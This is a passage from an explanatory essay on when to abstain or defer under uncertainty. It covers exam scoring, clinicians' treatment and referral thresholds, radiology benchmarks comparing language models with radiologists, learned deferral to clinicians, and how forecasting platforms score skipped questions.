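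In *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing*, Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues (2025) compared the results of 5,914 students on the two tests. Among students with the same score on the old test, those who had left more blanks generally did better on the new one. In the first year of the degree, leaving one standard deviation more blanks was associated with a score 0.47 standard deviations higher. The difference shrank each year, to 0.22 in the fifth. First-year students therefore seem to have withheld the most answers worth giving.

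The pattern did not hold for everyone. When van Wijk and colleagues divided the fifth-year students into groups with similar results, more blanks mostly went with lower scores on the new test. They suggest that risk aversion and exam technique explain the differences between students, but they measured neither. Besides dropping the question mark, the new test adapts its questions to each student's level.

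A more controlled experiment suggests how good the withheld answers were. In *The don't know option in progress testing*, Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015) gave 337 trainee radiologists 100 true-or-false questions with a "don't know" option and a one-point penalty for wrong answers, then measured their knowledge with 100 similar questions that they had to answer. Among trainees with equal knowledge and experience, every 10 extra uses of "don't know" lowered the score by 3.9 points for men and 2.5 for women.

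Under this scoring, an answer with probability q of being right gains 2q − 1 points on average. The men lost 0.39 points per "don't know", which would mean that their withheld answers had about a 70% chance of being right. The same calculation gives about 63% for the women. These estimates are rough because they come from comparing different people, but both are above the 50% threshold. Women used "don't know" slightly more often but lost less each time, so men and women of equal knowledge ended up with similar scores. Trainees who knew more also lost more with each "don't know", probably because they left more partial knowledge unused.

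An exam board may still have reason to allow blanks. Ravesloot and colleagues found that the reliability of scores averaged 0.74 with the "don't know" option and 0.62 without it, where 1 is perfect. The option reduces the noise that lucky guesses add to scores, but it systematically lowers the scores of people who are needlessly cautious.

### Thresholds for treating and testing

A doctor has no scoring rule to consult and has to weigh what a treatment could do to the patient. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has a disease, H the harm of treating someone who does not, and p the probability of disease. Compared with doing nothing, treatment is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average, so it is the better choice when

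p > H/(H + B).

This is the same formula as before, with L = H/B. If treatment does four times as much good to a sick patient as harm to a healthy one, the threshold is 20%. The doctor should then treat many patients who probably don't have the disease, which would make no sense if the only aim were to name the right diagnosis.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), two American physicians, added the option of testing first in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*. Suppose a test detects a share Se of the patients who have the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears a share Sp of those who don't (its specificity). The test itself does harm T, and the doctor treats only if the result is positive. Testing is then worth

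p × Se × B − (1 − p)(1 − Sp)H − T.

Setting this equal to zero gives the testing threshold, above which the test is better than doing nothing:

[(1 − Sp)H + T] / [(1 − Sp)H + Se × B].

Setting it equal to the value of immediate treatment gives a higher threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing:

(Sp × H − T) / [Sp × H + (1 − Se)B].

Suppose a patient may have a blood clot in the lung (the numbers here are invented). Treatment is worth B = 4 if there is a clot and does harm H = 1, mainly through bleeding, if there isn't. A scan detects 90% of clots, correctly clears 95% of patients without one, and does harm T = 0.04. The testing threshold is 0.09/3.65, or 2.5%, and the threshold for immediate treatment is 0.91/1.35, or 67%. The doctor should scan if the probability of a clot is between these two thresholds.

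| Probability of a clot | Do nothing | Scan first | Treat at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −0.05 | −0.95 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | 2.83 | 3.00 |

The scan is most useful at 20%, where treating immediately and doing nothing are equally good. At 1%, a positive result is too likely to be a false alarm, and at 80%, a negative result is too likely to be a missed clot. A more harmful scan, with T = 0.3, would be worth doing only between about 10% and 48%, and one with T above 0.68 would never be worth doing.

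Waiting works much like ordering a test. The patient's symptoms over the next week can serve as the result, and the clinician weighs the harm of delay instead of the harm of a scan.

This doctor needs two confidence thresholds. The doctor must be at least 97.5% sure that there is no clot to send the patient home without a scan, but only 67% sure that there is a clot to treat the patient without a scan. A language model answering trivia questions can use one threshold because one wrong answer usually does about as much harm as another.

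### Confidence and requests for help

These thresholds are only as good as the doctor's estimate of p, and doctors' confidence can be a poor guide to whether they are right. In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, Meyer, Payne and colleagues (2013) gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The physicians gave diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10 as more information appeared. Before seeing the decisive test results, they also said what help they wanted, such as more tests, a second opinion or a referral.

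The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and only 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. Read as percentages (72% and 64%), those ratings were about 17 points too high on the easier cases and 58 points too high on the harder ones. Physicians who were more confident asked for fewer extra tests. Physicians overall asked for more reference material on the harder cases.

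In the harder cases, as with Koriat and Goldsmith's deceptive questions, people were confident in answers that were mostly wrong. But four cases are too few to show how often this happens in practice, and researchers who want hard cases may pick unusually misleading ones.

### Cancer referrals by British GPs

In *Determinants of physicians' referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) separated doctors' estimates of risk from their willingness to act. They studied general practitioners (GPs) in England, who can refer a patient with suspected cancer to be seen within two weeks. A GP with a low threshold for referring readily hands cases over.

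National guidance puts that threshold at a 3% risk of cancer. By the treatment formula, this means that referring a patient who has cancer does about 32 times as much good as an unnecessary referral does harm. A GP should decide against referral only when at least 97% sure that the patient doesn't have cancer.

Two hundred GPs read nine descriptions of patients who might have bowel cancer. For each one, they rated how likely they were to refer the patient on a five-step scale and said whether the risk was negligible, low, medium or high. They then saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk and could revise both answers. Afterwards they rated the benefits and harms of referral for patients, for the health service or society, and for themselves or their practice.

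Judged risk had the largest effect. Each higher category of risk raised the likelihood of referral by 0.56 steps, after accounting for the GPs' values. Among GPs who judged the risk to be the same, each higher category of perceived benefit to patients added 0.15 steps, and each higher category of perceived harm to the health service or society subtracted 0.09. GPs also referred more if they thought missing a cancer was much worse than referring someone unnecessarily. A 50-point difference on that question's 0-to-100 scales added about 0.15 steps.

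The algorithm slightly lowered the GPs' risk estimates and made the GPs a little less likely to refer. If "uncertain" counts as a wrong response, the share of responses that followed the 3% guideline rose from 69% to 75%. There was no clear sign that the algorithm weakened the influence of the GPs' values, so two doctors who see the same risk estimate can still make different decisions.

The order of the questions leaves some doubt about cause and effect. The GPs rated benefits and harms after deciding about the nine patients, so some may have given ratings that justified their decisions.

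### How far doctors' thresholds differ

GPs' willingness to refer seems fairly stable. In two earlier studies by Kostopoulou's group, 165 GPs judged patients with possible bowel cancer and, about a year apart, patients with possible cancer of the upper digestive tract. Those who referred readily in one study tended to do so in the other, but their discrimination, or ability to tell which patients needed referral, did not correlate between the studies. Kostopoulou and colleagues also cite a national analysis of GP practices, which found that differences in referral thresholds accounted for more missed cancers than differences in discrimination.

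The size of the variation is harder to establish because the GPs in the 2025 study judged risk in words. Their decisions don't give a numerical threshold for each doctor in the way that Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments did for students. But the GPs also said how many patients without cancer they would accept referring to find one with cancer. The median was 33, which implies a threshold of 1 in 34, or 2.9%, almost exactly the threshold in the national guideline. However, 17% of the GPs would accept 90 or more, which implies a threshold of about 1%, and another group of answers clustered at 20, which implies nearly 5%.

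These figures may be a poor guide to what the GPs would do with a patient, because they didn't clearly predict which GPs referred the patients in the descriptions. Kostopoulou and colleagues think doctors don't naturally reason with such numbers and rely instead on ideas such as "better safe than sorry". Kumaran and colleagues used the same phrase in their prompt to GPT-4o.

The GPs answered five questions about their tolerance of uncertainty, such as whether they would rather refer a patient than wait and see. Their answers did not significantly predict referral, but the data were too weak to rule out that tolerance of uncertainty explains some of the variation.

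The evidence on legal liability is thinner still. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that the benefits and harms GPs saw for themselves or their practice, which could include a lawsuit over a missed cancer, did not detectably influence referral. But they didn't ask about lawsuits, and the patients were imaginary, so the GPs faced no risk of being sued. They acknowledge that pressure from health authorities and hospitals may matter more in a real clinic, and the same is probably true of the fear of being sued.

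## Clinicians and AI systems on the same cases

Researchers have mostly studied doctors and language models separately, with different questions, penalties and ways of declining, so the results can't show which of the two abstains better. A fair comparison would give both the same cases, option to decline and scoring rule. The closest so far is RadLE 2.0 (Radiology's Last Exam), which the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released in 2026.

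The lab gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. Both the models and the radiologists could either name a diagnosis and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 4, or reply "I don't know". The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that the radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

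### How RadLE 2.0 scores confidence

Suvrankar Datta, who heads the lab, explained the scoring in an interview with ReachMD. A correct diagnosis earns points equal to the stated confidence, a wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" earns 0. The maximum for 200 cases is then 800 points, so the published scale probably multiplies these scores by 2.5.

Under this rule, a diagnosis with probability p of being right, given with confidence k, earns k(2p − 1) points on average. That is positive only when p is above 50%, so the rule works like an error penalty of 1. Above 50%, the average rises with k, so it is best to claim full confidence. A radiologist who is 60% sure can expect 0.8 points by claiming a confidence of 4, but only 0.4 by claiming 2. Below 50%, the best choices are a confidence of 0 and "I don't know", which both earn nothing. The score therefore rewards recognizing which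 cases one is more likely than not to get right but, unlike the Brier score, doesn't reward accurate confidence.

A threshold of 50% is also low for medicine. A radiologist who thinks a wrong diagnosis does nine times as much harm as a right one does good should name a diagnosis only when at least 90% sure, but that caution would lower their score here. If the panel members were similarly cautious, their score understates what they knew.

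### What the radiologists did better

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of any model and nearly matched the panel of radiologists, but it can't have scored higher than Claude Fable 5's 758, which left it at least 230 points behind them. The radiologists' lead therefore doesn't come mainly from knowing more than the best models. They must have put more confidence in their right diagnoses, put less in their wrong ones, or declined more of the cases they would have got wrong.

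The total score doesn't show how many cases a reader got right, got wrong or declined. Suppose three readers give every answer with full confidence. On the 2,000-point scale, the first scores 1,000 by getting 150 cases right and 50 wrong, with no abstentions. The second gets the same score with 125 right, 25 wrong and 50 declined (25% of cases), and the third with 100 right and 100 declined (50%).

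The Decoder reports that the open-weight models and those built for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence. Several leading commercial models also made many misdiagnoses with high confidence. The CRASH Lab's team concluded that several models would have scored much better by abstaining more often. With an error penalty of 1, that means they answered many cases in which they were right less than half the time.

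The test put the panel, but not the models, at a disadvantage. Radiologists who are unsure in practice usually read the patient's history, ask a colleague or look in a textbook, but in the test, answering "I don't know" ended the case. Datta told ReachMD that the lab began the project by imagining a patient who gives a chatbot a single image and asks for the diagnosis.

The models are also improving quickly. The first version of RadLE, which Datta and colleagues published in September 2025, had 50 difficult cases and measured only accuracy. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro through its web interface. Three runs through the programming interface, with more reasoning, scored between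 52% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 has had two successors since it scored 758 on the second version, so a current model may score well above that.

One case from the first version suggests how an option to decline could have prevented an error. The patient had appendicitis, but GPT-5 diagnosed intussusception of the small bowel, in which one part of the bowel slides into another. In its written reasoning, it debated two kinds of intussusception, then considered Crohn's disease before settling on its final answer. Datta and colleagues describe this as a reluctant wrong decision. GPT-5 expressed plenty of doubt in its reasoning, but a test that counts only right answers gives a model no reason to decline when it is unsure.

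### The handover index

RadLE 2.0 also has a handover index, which measures how well a model could share work with a radiologist. The index combines how reliable the model's answers are when it works alone, what share of cases it handles alone, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist.

Any one of these measures would be easy to game on its own. Suppose a model would get 100 of the 200 cases right if it answered them all. If it answers only 100 and gets 80 right, its accuracy is 80%, its coverage is 50%, and it has abstained on 80 of the 100 cases it would have got wrong. The same model could avoid all 100 errors by abstaining on every case, or reach full coverage by answering every case and avoiding none of them.

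Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first on this index, while Claude Fable 5 had the best overall score and Gemini 3 Pro the best accuracy. According to The Decoder, Meta had recently cut Muse Spark 1.1's hallucination rate nearly in half by having it decline to answer more often instead of giving wrong answers.

Handing a case to a specialist helps only if the specialist does better than the model would have. That is far from certain on these cases, because the radiologists earned just under half of the available points.

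### Studies of clinicians and AI that don't measure abstention

Most other studies that include both clinicians and AI systems measure accuracy, or how often clinicians accept the system's advice. The Decoder mentions two medical agents, MIRA and AMIE, that performed about as well as general practitioners in simulated consultations. This is evidence of how well the agents handle consultations, but not of whether they hand over the ones they should.

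AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study in *Radiology* of people reading chest images with advice from a language model. The collaboration worked better when the model was more confident (odds ratio 3.82) and when the reader was more expert (2.06). Better explanations from the model made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but more likely to accept wrong ones. Readers' expertise protected them against wrong suggestions more than their confidence did. These findings concern agreement with the model rather than abstention, since a reader can reject a suggestion and give another diagnosis, or accept one with misgivings, without abstaining.

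In the same study, the model's accuracy rose from 27% to 76% when experts described the images in words. Many of its errors must have come from misreading the images, not from reasoning badly about what they showed. A system that is unsure could therefore ask a radiologist what the image shows instead of handing over the whole case. This may not save any time, because describing the image is a large part of a radiologist's work.

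Clinicians can be badly overconfident on hard images. In an Israeli study, professionals diagnosed only about 37% of difficult X-rays correctly but were about 80% confident, as the news site ynet reported in *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (2026). RadLE 2.0 therefore doesn't prove that radiologists generally know their limits, only that they knew them better than the models did on one set of 200 cases.

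### Medical tests of models alone

Three recent tests of how models abstain on medical questions included no clinicians for comparison. All three altered multiple-choice exam questions so that declining to answer became a sensible response.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on two sets of exam-style questions and on real cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. It replaced the correct answer with "None of the above", "I don't know" or "I need assistance". On the real cases, with three wrong options left, GPT-5.2 chose the replacement as follows.

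| Replacement for the correct answer | How often GPT-5.2 chose it |
|---|---|
| None of the above | about 50% |
| I don't know | 25% |
| I need assistance | 20% |

GPT-4o chose "None of the above" 30% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from choosing among the four options at random. All four Gemma 3 models chose it less often than chance. Even when the only other option was a wrong answer, the models chose "I need assistance" just 36% of the time on average, below the 50% expected by chance.

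"None of the above" is an answer that can be right or wrong, and a model that has ruled out every option can choose it with full confidence, whereas "I don't know" expresses uncertainty. Guo and colleagues treat all three wordings as the same decision because each avoids a wrong answer, and they infer from a gap between these two that models are reluctant to admit uncertainty. The difference in meaning may also explain part of the gap.

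They also define a "humility deficit", which is a model's accuracy when the correct answer is present minus its abstention rate when it is missing. The deficit generally grows with model size, but this may be less bad than it sounds, because the deficit can grow even when a model improves on both measures. If a larger model raises accuracy from 50% to 80% and abstention from 20% to 40%, its deficit grows from 30 points to 40. GPT-5.2 did abstain more than GPT-4o. The abstention rates themselves are more informative, and they are worryingly low.

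Asking the models to reason in writing helped a little, raising abstention by 8.5, 4.0 and 2.4 percentage points on the three sets, with the smallest gain on the real cases. But it lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 10 to 13 points when the correct answer was listed with three wrong ones.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedAbstain, a test that removes information from questions but keeps the correct answer. Each question has four versions: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one missing a key detail, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1-mini chose which details to remove. Doctors face similar gaps, since patients rarely mention everything relevant the first time.

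Machcha and colleagues measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible answers instead of one. A larger set means more uncertainty. They used 30% of the questions to find a cut-off at which the set should contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time. In the simpler form of the method, the set contains every option whose probability is above the cut-off. If a model gives four options 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, a cut-off of 10% leaves the first two in the set.

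Adding the option to abstain generally enlarged the sets far more than removing a key detail did. Models abstained most when the question lacked the detail and offered the option. Larger models, worked examples and written reasoning brought little improvement.

Part of the effect of the "abstain" option may come from the method, so it doesn't necessarily show that the option makes models think harder about what they don't know. Any probability a model moves to "abstain" has to come from the other options, including the correct one. The cut-off then has to fall to keep the correct answer in the set 90% of the time, and a lower cut-off lets in more options. Sets can therefore grow without any change in how the model ranks the diagnoses. The weak response to missing information is more troubling, although some of the altered questions may still have been answerable without the detail.

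*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedQAbstain, which removes the correct answer from the choices and adds the option "I abstain". The prompt presents abstaining as a safety decision with clinical consequences. Leading models still rarely abstained, even when they were shown only the options without the question. With four options and no question, a model has roughly a one-in-four chance of being right. If abstaining scores zero, it should therefore abstain whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a third of the credit for a correct one.

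### Would clinicians do better?

Cocchieri and colleagues describe a mismatch between the models' behaviour and clinical norms. But those norms are about what clinicians should do, and clinicians who took the same test might behave much like the models.

One reason is that exams nearly always include the correct answer. Suppose a doctor has ruled out every option but one, and the last one fits badly. Using invented figures, say the correct answer fits that badly in 10% of normal questions, and the best wrong answer does in 80% of faulty questions, which have no correct option. If the doctor thinks 1 question in 100 is faulty, the last option still has a 93% chance of being right (0.099 out of 0.107), and choosing it is sensible. If the doctor thinks half the questions are faulty, the chance drops to 11%, and the same doctor, with the same knowledge, should decline to answer.

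Like clinicians, models have presumably learned from exam questions to expect that one of the options is correct, so a test that omits the correct answer partly measures how strongly they hold that expectation. To find out whether clinicians give it up more easily, researchers would need to test them with the same instructions.

If the correct answer is removed from every question, abstaining is always right, so a cautious clinician would score well even if they would also abstain whenever they had the correct diagnosis. MedAbstain avoids this by also offering the option to abstain on questions that keep their correct answer. A test of clinicians would need to mix both kinds of question and state the penalty.

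### Deferring to a clinician who may be wrong

These tests treat abstaining as safe. In a hospital, when a system abstains, someone else has to decide, and they can also be wrong. Learned deferral accounts for this by training or tuning a system to hand over the cases that a clinician is more likely to get right than the system is.

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, and h the probability that the clinician would be right about the same case. If the error penalty is L and the clinician's time costs c, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average and deferring earns h − (1 − h)L − c. Deferring is better when

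p < h − c/(1 + L).

If the clinician's time costs nothing, the penalty for a wrong answer, L, drops out of the rule. Either the system or the clinician will answer, so the choice depends only on which is less likely to be wrong. If the clinician's time does have a cost, a higher L makes that cost matter less.

Suppose a model is 80% sure of its reading of a chest scan, with L = 3 and c = 0.2. The usual formula gives a threshold of 75%, so the model would answer. But if a radiologist would be right about 92% of such scans, the threshold rises to 87%, and the model should defer because deferring scores 0.48 on average and answering scores 0.20.

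If the only radiologist available would be right on 70% of such scans, the cut-off falls to 65%, so the model should diagnose a case itself even when it is only 68% sure. At that confidence, answering loses 0.28 points on average, compared with 0.40 for deferring. Since both options lose points, it may be best to order another scan before making a diagnosis.

The best cut-off can therefore differ between two hospitals that use the same model. Each row of the next table, which is also invented, covers a quarter of the cases, and the model's confidence is calibrated. The penalties are the same as before, so a case is worth deferring if the clinician is more than 5 points better than the model.

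| Model's confidence | Specialist right | Generalist right | Defer to the specialist? | Defer to the generalist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 85% | no | no |
| 85% | 93% | 80% | yes | no |
| 70% | 90% | 68% | yes | no |
| 55% | 80% | 65% | yes | yes |

The model alone would be right 76% of the time. When paired with the specialist, it should defer three quarters of the cases, and together they reach 89.5% accuracy, slightly better than the specialist alone (88.75%). When paired with the generalist, it should defer only a quarter, and together they reach 79%, compared with 74.5% for the generalist alone.

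If the second hospital copied the first one's cut-off, the model would send the generalist three times as many cases and overall accuracy would fall to 77%. The average score, counting the generalist's time, would drop from 0.10 to −0.07.

Datta argued in the ReachMD interview that even an AI system with 99.9% accuracy shouldn't diagnose without a human check, because one patient in 1,000 would still come to harm. Under the deferral rule, whether to require that check depends on how well the human performs. If a radiologist with a higher error rate than the system makes the final decision, the check will harm more patients than it protects. The check helps if the radiologist can recognise the system's rare errors without overruling too many of its correct answers.

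Datta takes a similar view where no doctor is available. India has about 19 radiologists per million people, and Datta would rather a village without a trained doctor have an autonomous chatbot than rely on someone selling medicines over the counter. In the formula, such a village has a very high cost of deferral or a very low h.

### How a system learns when to defer

A system can learn this rule during training. In a method that Mozannar and Sontag published in 2020, the model has one output for each diagnosis and one for "defer". The training data include the correct diagnosis and a clinician's diagnosis for each case. The loss for each case is −log(output for the correct diagnosis), plus −log(output for "defer") if the clinician was right.

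Suppose that, for a certain kind of scan, the true probabilities of two diagnoses are 70% and 30%, and clinicians are right 80% of the time. The loss is lowest when the outputs for the two diagnoses and "defer" are in the proportions 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.8, or 39%, 17% and 44% when scaled to add up to 100%. "Defer" is correctly the largest, because the clinicians' 80% accuracy exceeds the 70% probability of the likelier diagnosis. The method learns to make this comparison without anyone estimating either number separately.

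CoDoC, which researchers at Google described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, decides when to defer to a clinician without changing the diagnostic model. It requires a set of past cases with the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the eventual diagnosis for each. It works out whether the model or the clinicians were more reliable at each level of the score, then defers in the ranges where the clinicians were more reliable. It never uses the image, so a hospital can apply it to a commercial model whose workings are secret.

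On records from British breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual procedure, in which two people read each mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. It missed the same share of cancers and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial models.

CoDoC, however, has to treat two images alike if they get the same score, even when the model is more reliable on one of them. Datta gives the example of a model that is excellent at pneumonia but often names the wrong bone when it finds a fracture. Deciding separately for each finding would help. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes chest X-ray models that do this, withholding a finding when its entropy is too high and returning the scan to a radiologist. The models' errors fell by up to a third,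 but radiologists will get some of the withheld findings wrong, so the benefit to patients could be smaller.

A randomised trial in Sweden, MASAI, tested a related arrangement on about 106,000 women. An AI system scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest scores and one read the rest, whereas in the comparison group two radiologists read every mammogram. In results from 2025, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and needed 44% fewer readings. The system never made a decision alone, so the trial tested a way to distribute radiologists' attention rather than a model that answers some cases and defers others. The radiologists also saw the system's marks on suspicious images, which may explain much of the increase in detection.

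### The data a hospital needs

Any hospital that sets its own cut-off needs labelled local medical cases to guarantee an error limit. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) studied how many questions about medical images a system can answer without review while staying within a guaranteed error limit. They tested nine confidence scores on five general-purpose models and found that scores trained on ordinary photographs transferred poorly to medical images.

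Deferral needs more than that, because h has to come from the hospital's own clinicians. If they were right about 45 of 50 past cases in one range of scores, the estimate of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 points. In the example above, the decision to defer depended on a difference of 5 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 860 cases in that range alone.

The cases also have to be typical of those a clinic sees. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) reports on a system that shows radiologists how reliable an AI reading of a mammogram is. The system detected 93% of cancers, and 94.6% of the women it classed as clear had no cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than 1 woman in 100 has cancer, so calling every mammogram clear would be right more than 99% of the time. The test must therefore have included a much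 larger share of cancers than ordinary screening does, and a cut-off chosen on such a set could be far from the best one for a clinic.

### When deferral changes the clinician

Past records show how accurate clinicians were when they read every case. Once a system takes over the easy cases, a radiologist reads only the hard ones and may become more tired, or more suspicious of everything. Datta also warned in the ReachMD interview that radiologists who find an AI tool reliable gradually stop checking its output. If they can see the model's opinion on a deferred case, their errors may start to resemble the model's, making deferral less useful.

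Clinicians may also lose skill. The Decoder cites a 2025 Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths at a rate of 22.4%, down from 28.4% before they began using AI. If the same happened to radiologists, h would fall, lowering the best cut-off. The model would then keep more cases, and the radiologists would get even less practice. A hospital can detect this loss of skill only if its clinicians continue to read some cases without the model, including ones it would not have deferred.

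## When forecasters decline to forecast

People who don't know the answer to a factual question have to guess or leave it blank, but when asked about the future they can also give a probability, usually a sensible one even if they know very little. Suppose a forecaster has to say whether a heart patient will be back in hospital within a month, and knows only that 20% of such patients return (an invented figure). The forecaster can say 20%, the base rate, and the hospital can use that to plan its beds. Saying 50% would be a bad forecast, because past cases suggest a much lower risk.

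A forecaster who says 20% is giving a probability, not claiming that an answer is right, so the threshold for answering a factual question doesn't apply. Whether forecasters benefit from declining depends on how their forecasts are scored.

### The Brier score

The usual penalty for a probability forecast is the Brier score, which Damani and colleagues built into their training reward. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of a 20% chance that a patient will return to hospital scores 0.04 if the patient stays out and 0.64 if the patient returns.

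If the event has a true probability p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The second part is zero when q = p, so honest reporting is best here too. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Even a forecast of the true probability p has an expected loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%, 0.16 at 20% and about 0.01 at 1%.

Ignorance worsens a forecaster's expected score by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose half of the heart patients have a 5% risk of returning and the other half have a 35% risk. A forecaster who can tell the two groups apart expects a score of 0.1375, and one who gives everybody the base rate of 20% expects 0.16. Not knowing which group a patient belongs to therefore worsens the expected score by 0.0225 per patient.

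### When the crowd's forecast fills the gap

Suppose a platform scores a skipped question as if the forecaster had given the crowd's forecast, c. Skipping then has an expected loss of p(1 − p) + (c − p)². The part that comes from chance is the same either way, so the expected gain from answering is

(c − p)² − (q − p)².

A forecaster gains by answering only when their forecast is nearer to the true probability than the crowd's. If the crowd says 0.70, the forecaster says 0.60 and the true probability is 0.62, the gain is 0.08² − 0.02², or 0.006. With these two forecasts, the forecaster gains whenever the true probability is below 0.65, the midpoint between them.

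A gain of 0.006 is tiny compared with the effect of luck on any one question. This forecaster scores 0.07 worse than the crowd if the event happens and 0.13 better if it doesn't. It would take about 1,000 such questions to distinguish the gain clearly from chance, so forecasters can go a long time without finding out whether they were right to answer.

Forecasters also don't know the true probability when they decide whether to answer. A forecaster who takes her own 0.60 at face value expects to gain 0.01 by answering, and by the same reasoning she would never skip a question. Skipping makes sense if she thinks the crowd knows more than she does and she can't see its forecast. If she can see it, she can move her own forecast towards it instead. Skipping under this rule therefore means deferring to the crowd. As with a radiologist whose time costs nothing, the decision depends only on which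 of the two is likely to do better.

### How the platforms score a skipped question

The Good Judgment Project recruited volunteers between 2011 and 2015 for a forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. They could forecast on any open question as often as they wanted, according to *Compromising improves forecasting*. Participants reported that anyone who skipped a question received the median score of the group members who had answered it. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* describes a platform for predicting disease outbreaks that applied the same rule daily. Participants received the median score of the active forecasters for each day before their own first forecast on a question, so they had an incentive to start as soon as they expected to beat most of those forecasters.

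Good Judgment Open, a public site that grew out of the project, ranks people by how far their Brier scores fall below or above the crowd's median. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that a skipped question counts as 0, "so you aren't penalized". On a yes-or-no question, the median score is in effect the score of the median forecast, so the calculation above applies. The site adds up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles the gain in the example to 0.012. People cannot withdraw a forecast, so they can't abstain once they see that they are going to do badly.

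Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that the rule also isn't proper, meaning that forecasters can sometimes expect a better score by reporting a probability they don't believe. This can happen when a question closes early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening on day 10 and can't happen later, but the question is due to stay open for 100 days. If the event happens, the question closes and the first ten days make up the whole average. If it doesn't, they make up a tenth of it. The best forecast for those ten days is then about 53%, even though the event has only a 10% chance of happening.

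Metaculus, another large forecasting site, avoids this by scoring the days after a question closes early as zero. Its scores use the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the Baseline score compares a forecast with 50% on a yes-or-no question, and the Peer score compares it with the average score of the other forecasters. Some rankings add up the scores and others average them, which changes when skipping a question helps a forecaster's rank.

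| Ranking | Effect of skipping a question | When skipping helps |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | no effect on the average | the question is harder than one's usual ones |
| Good Judgment Open, total | 0 | one expects to do worse than the median |
| Metaculus Peer score, total | 0 | one expects to do worse than the average of the others |
| Metaculus Peer score, average | no effect on the average, above a minimum | one expects to do worse than one's own average |
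| Metaculus Baseline score, total | 0 | one expects to do worse than a forecast of 50% |

On the Baseline score, a blank and a forecast of 50% both earn nothing. A well-calibrated forecast of 60% earns about 3 points on average and one of 80% earns 28, so the only reason to skip a question is to save effort. On the Peer score, a blank still earns 0, but a 50% forecast can lose points. If everyone else says 95% and that is the true probability, a forecaster who says 50% can expect to lose about 49 points.

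The Peer score also sets a lower standard than Good Judgment Open's score. Suppose three people forecast 50%, 70% and 90%, and the true probability is 70%. A fourth person who copies the median would get 0 on Good Judgment Open, but can expect about 8 Peer points, because the median forecast scores better than the average participant's. Metaculus often hides the crowd's forecast at the start of a tournament question to prevent such copying.

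Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament entrants by their total Peer score and divided the prize money in proportion to the square of that total. Someone with twice the total gets four times the prize, so good forecasters have a strong incentive to answer every question. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* says that the Peer Accuracy medal instead uses an average, and treats anyone with fewer than 30 questions' worth of coverage as if they had 30. A forecaster with 40 questions and an average of 20 would lower that average to 19.6 by answering a question worth 5 points. A forecaster with only 20 questions would raise their average with the same answer, because their total would still be divided by 30.

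Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, also give forecasters a reason to abstain. *Scoring Rules* notes that ranking people by profit discourages them from forecasting long-term questions, presumably because a bet ties up their money until the question resolves.

### Which questions forecasters choose

If forecasters follow these incentives and know their own strengths, the best forecasters should answer more questions, and forecasters in general should do better on the questions they pick. The evidence supports the first prediction but not the second.

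Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters tend to choose to answer more questions than bad ones. Taking this pattern into account improved estimates of a person's ability beyond what their forecasts alone could provide. Good forecasters may answer more because they are more interested, or they may get better through practice, and people who do badly may lose heart and answer less. The finding therefore doesn't show that good forecasters skip the right questions.

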